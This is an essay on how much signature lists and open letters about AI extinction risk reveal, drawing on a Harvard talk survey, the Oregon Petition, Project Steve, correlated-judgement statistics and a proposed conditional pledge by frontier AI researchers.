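On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended Soares's talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 attendees who completed identical surveys before and after the talk. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was about 50%. The median among the AI researchers in Grace's survey was 5%.

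Kestin and Soares also asked people whether they agreed with the CAIS sentence, and compared the answers with two earlier polls that used the same wording.

| Group | Number of people | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Audience before the talk, 2026 | 89 | 93% |
| US voters, July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | 273 | About 40% |

An organiser at the door could have collected about 83 signatures from these 89 people and announced overwhelming support at Harvard, but support among the university's undergraduates was closer to 40%. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, eight were faculty or academic researchers, and about half worked outside academia.

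People who had heard little about the arguments arrived with much the same estimates as those who had heard a great deal, so knowledge of the subject doesn't explain the high estimates. The more likely explanation is that worried people are more interested in attending a talk with that title. The talk itself made less difference, raising the average estimate from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Self-selection is only one reason for the gap with the researchers. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which Grace had not done. They also point out that researchers are self-selected, since people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid working in it. The researchers' 5% is therefore not a neutral baseline, although it is a far better guide to opinion in the field than the audience's 50%.

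### The Oregon Petition and Project Steve

Two older campaigns, one about climate and one about evolution, show how a long list can mislead and how a joke can expose it.

The Oregon Petition claims that human greenhouse gases are not disrupting the climate. According to Snopes, it had 31,487 signatures in October 2016, and its organisers presented them as proof that scientists had reached no consensus. FLI's pause letter has almost the same number, 31,810. Anyone impressed by one total should be equally impressed by the other. The petition was stricter on paper, because it required signatories to have at least a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject. About 40% had no higher degree, and outsiders had little means of checking any of the signatories.

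The organisers also collected the names in a misleading way. They sent out the petition with a manuscript laid out like an article in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. According to Skeptical Science, the academy announced in April 1998 that it had nothing to do with the petition and had not published the manuscript.

Scholars and Rogues (2015), a blog, counted everyone employed in the fields that were relevant by the petition's own criteria and found that the signatures came to 0.44% of them. A field in near-total agreement could still produce that many dissenters, so the list doesn't disprove a consensus. But the count doesn't show that the other 99.56% disagreed with the petition, since most of them had probably never been asked. The evidence that climate scientists agree comes from surveys and from their published research. A critic who dismissed the CAIS statement because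 only 1.6% of researchers had signed it would also be making the mistake of treating everyone who didn't sign as an opponent.

Explaining the petition's misleading technique in advance seems to reduce its influence. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* tested this in an experiment with 392 Americans, using text taken word for word from the petition's website. The text had less influence on people who had first read about the technique.

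The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American non-profit that defends the teaching of evolution, parodied creationists' lists of scientists who doubt Darwin. People kept asking NCSE to compile a longer list of scientists who accept evolution, but, according to NCSE's *Project Steve*, it did not want to suggest that the side with the longer list is right. Instead, it started a list that only scientists called Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, could join. It planned to stop at 100 names but had 220 after about a month and 1,500 by February 2025.

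About 1% of Americans have such a name, so NCSE's *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions* multiplies by 100 and infers that at least 150,000 scientists would endorse the statement. The method works because a person's first name has nothing to do with their view of evolution. However, "at least" is a little too strong. By NCSE's numbers, 1.6% of men and 0.4% of women have such a name, and men are over-represented in science. If 70% of scientists were men, 1.24% of scientists would qualify, and 1,500 Steves would represent about 121,000 scientists. On the other hand, NCSE circulated the statement quietly and many Steves never saw it, which biases the estimate downward.

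The comparison between the rival lists is more persuasive than the estimate. In April 2012 the creationist Discovery Institute's list had 840 names and NCSE's had 1,202. If 1% of the 840 were called Steve, the fair comparison was about 8 Steves against 1,202. This shows which side has more support without requiring the total number of scientists, because both lists draw on the same population. David H. Bailey, who did the count, also found that 59% of the Steves were qualified in a field close to evolution, compared with 31% of the Discovery Institute's signatories.

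The number of signatures on rival lists about AI does not show which view has more support. The British Computer Society collected more than 1,300 signatures in July 2023 for its letter denying that AI is an existential threat, while the CAIS statement had started with about 350. The society drew on people who work in information technology, CAIS looked for AI researchers and public figures, and the two may have put very different amounts of effort into recruiting.

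### Reading a single signature

A signature doesn't show that someone believes every word of a text, as Bruce Schneier's regret over the word "extinction" made clear. The Harvard answers give a rough idea of how much people who agree with the same sentence can differ. About 83 of the 89 people agreed with the CAIS sentence before the talk, but only 51 put the risk at 40% or higher, so at least 32 agreed with the sentence and put the risk below 40%.

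A signature also doesn't show how urgent the signatory thinks the problem is. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. A pandemic was still under way and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, so they asked whether the signatories really thought extinction from AI was equally pressing.

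A signature also stays on the list after the signatory's opinion changes. In October 2025, Mowshowitz thought many people's views on AI risk had become much worse since the CAIS statement, and suggested asking its signatories to reaffirm it. This would take little effort, and refusals would be at least as informative as reaffirmations.

Failing to sign is even harder to interpret. Of the 3,700 silent supporters in the invented example, 3,500 never heard from the organisers. Others may agree with a text but keep quiet for practical reasons, as Hinton partly did in March 2023. One couple had helped to fund research on existential risk from AI for several years but had declined to support earlier appeals for a pause, so it would have been wrong to count them as unconcerned in 2023. *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* explains why they endorsed that statement.

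A missing signature means more when the organiser reveals who was invited to sign. Tegmark did this for the 2025 statement when he wrote that none of the American company heads he had invited had signed. Readers can conclude that this very small group was unwilling to endorse a prohibition, but they cannot tell why.

### Many names, fewer judgements

Agreement among hundreds of people is strong evidence when they reach the same conclusion independently, but signatories rarely do. They read the same books, work in the same few places and can often see who has already signed. The CAIS statement went first to Hinton and a few other eminent researchers and then to the AI companies, so later signatories could take Hinton's judgement into account.

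Statisticians have a formula for what this does to the value of a crowd. If *n* people make estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent estimates. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error says nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together. With 300 people and a correlation of just 0.1, the answer is about 10. Adding names hardly helps, since 134,015 people with the same correlation would also be worth about 10.

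Nobody has measured how correlated the signatories' views are, so these figures only illustrate the problem. Signatories may also agree for a good reason, such as evidence that everyone in the field has seen, but a list still does not become more convincing in proportion to its length.

The eminence of signatories only partly makes up for a lack of independence among them. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for the same line of research, but LeCun rejects the other two's view of the danger. The prize rewards past discoveries, which take a different skill from forecasting. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2021.

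Forecasters with good records have made large errors in the other direction. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. So the public cannot simply adopt any one group's estimate of extinction risk. Eminent researchers still deserve a hearing on how the systems work and how they might fail, but their arguments on those questions are more useful than their signatures.

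### Common knowledge

Many defenders of open letters would accept all of this and reply that the letters were never meant to measure opinion. CAIS and FLI both said they wanted to create common knowledge, and a list does not have to be representative to do that.

Suppose 20 people at a company with 500 employees are worried about its work. Each would speak up if they knew that at least five colleagues would too, but each knows only about their own worry, so all 20 stay silent. An organiser privately recruits six of them and publishes the six names together. Each of the six can now see five other names, and the remaining 14 can see six, so all 20 are willing to speak, although they make up only 4% of the staff. Besides helping with publicity, recruiting launch signatories in private means that nobody has to go first.

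Politicians may need this kind of reassurance too. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter who sometimes speaks to policymakers commented that policymakers know they can't judge what is important, so credible public signals "give them cover" to act. AI companies also seem to care about public opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to sell the public on AGI, or people would be angry and not let it be built.

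The weakness in this defence is that a vague text creates common knowledge only of who signed it. Everyone could see that Schneier had signed a sentence about extinction, and many readers must have concluded that he feared it. A list of signatures can spread a false belief about what experts think as easily as a true one.

A list of signatures can also link people to a demand they never made. Mowshowitz refused to sign the pause letter but was glad at first that it existed, a reaction he now considers a mistake. He thinks that the letter weakened the CAIS statement, and that opponents have for years used the pause letter as "a club" against anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted that pause.

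Finally, a letter that changes what people are willing to say becomes a worse measure of what they thought before. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the coalition behind the 2025 statement, together with the poll, "creates a powerful consensus opinion". If the statement did help create a consensus, some people signed because others had, and their signatures are not independent evidence that the warning is right.

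### Conditional pledges

Signatures are weak evidence of conviction, partly because signing a letter usually requires little of the signer. A forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposes a more demanding commitment, in which researchers at frontier companies would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough people at every company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or keep coming to work but work only on safety.

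The condition addresses the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described, since nobody would have to stop alone. The inspiration was a moratorium on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. The biologists who pioneered that research agreed to stop because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

Pledgers would give their real names and prove where they worked. The website would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. In the meantime, it would publish a running total for each company under a label such as "Org. A". Even if the pledge never took effect, the totals would show how many insiders were prepared to make a sacrifice.

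How much the pledge would show depends on how likely pledgers think they are to have to keep it. Suppose stopping work would cost a researcher $100,000 in lost pay. If she sees a 2% chance that enough others will join, her expected cost is $2,000. At 50%, it is $50,000. A high threshold therefore keeps the expected cost low, at least until the number of pledgers gets close to it, while a low threshold raises the cost but makes the pledge less likely to slow AI development. Being able to withdraw if their circumstances changed would also lower pledgers' expected cost.

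The plan faces serious practical obstacles. The post concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Many researchers in the United States have visas tied to their jobs and would have 60 days to find another sponsor if dismissed. The provisional list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff might face consequences beyond losing their jobs. Because every company has to reach the threshold, too few pledges at any one of them would block the plan.

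According to the post, even a failure would be useful, as evidence that researchers are reluctant to act and that governments should not leave the industry to regulate itself. That inference is weak, as is inferring dissent from a missing signature, because a total doesn't show why people are absent from it. One researcher may fear deportation, and another may see no danger.

OpenAI's staff showed that a conditional threat can work. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and he was back within days. Because the total number of employees was known, the list also showed what share of them had signed. But Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they were risking much less than a researcher who quits without another job.
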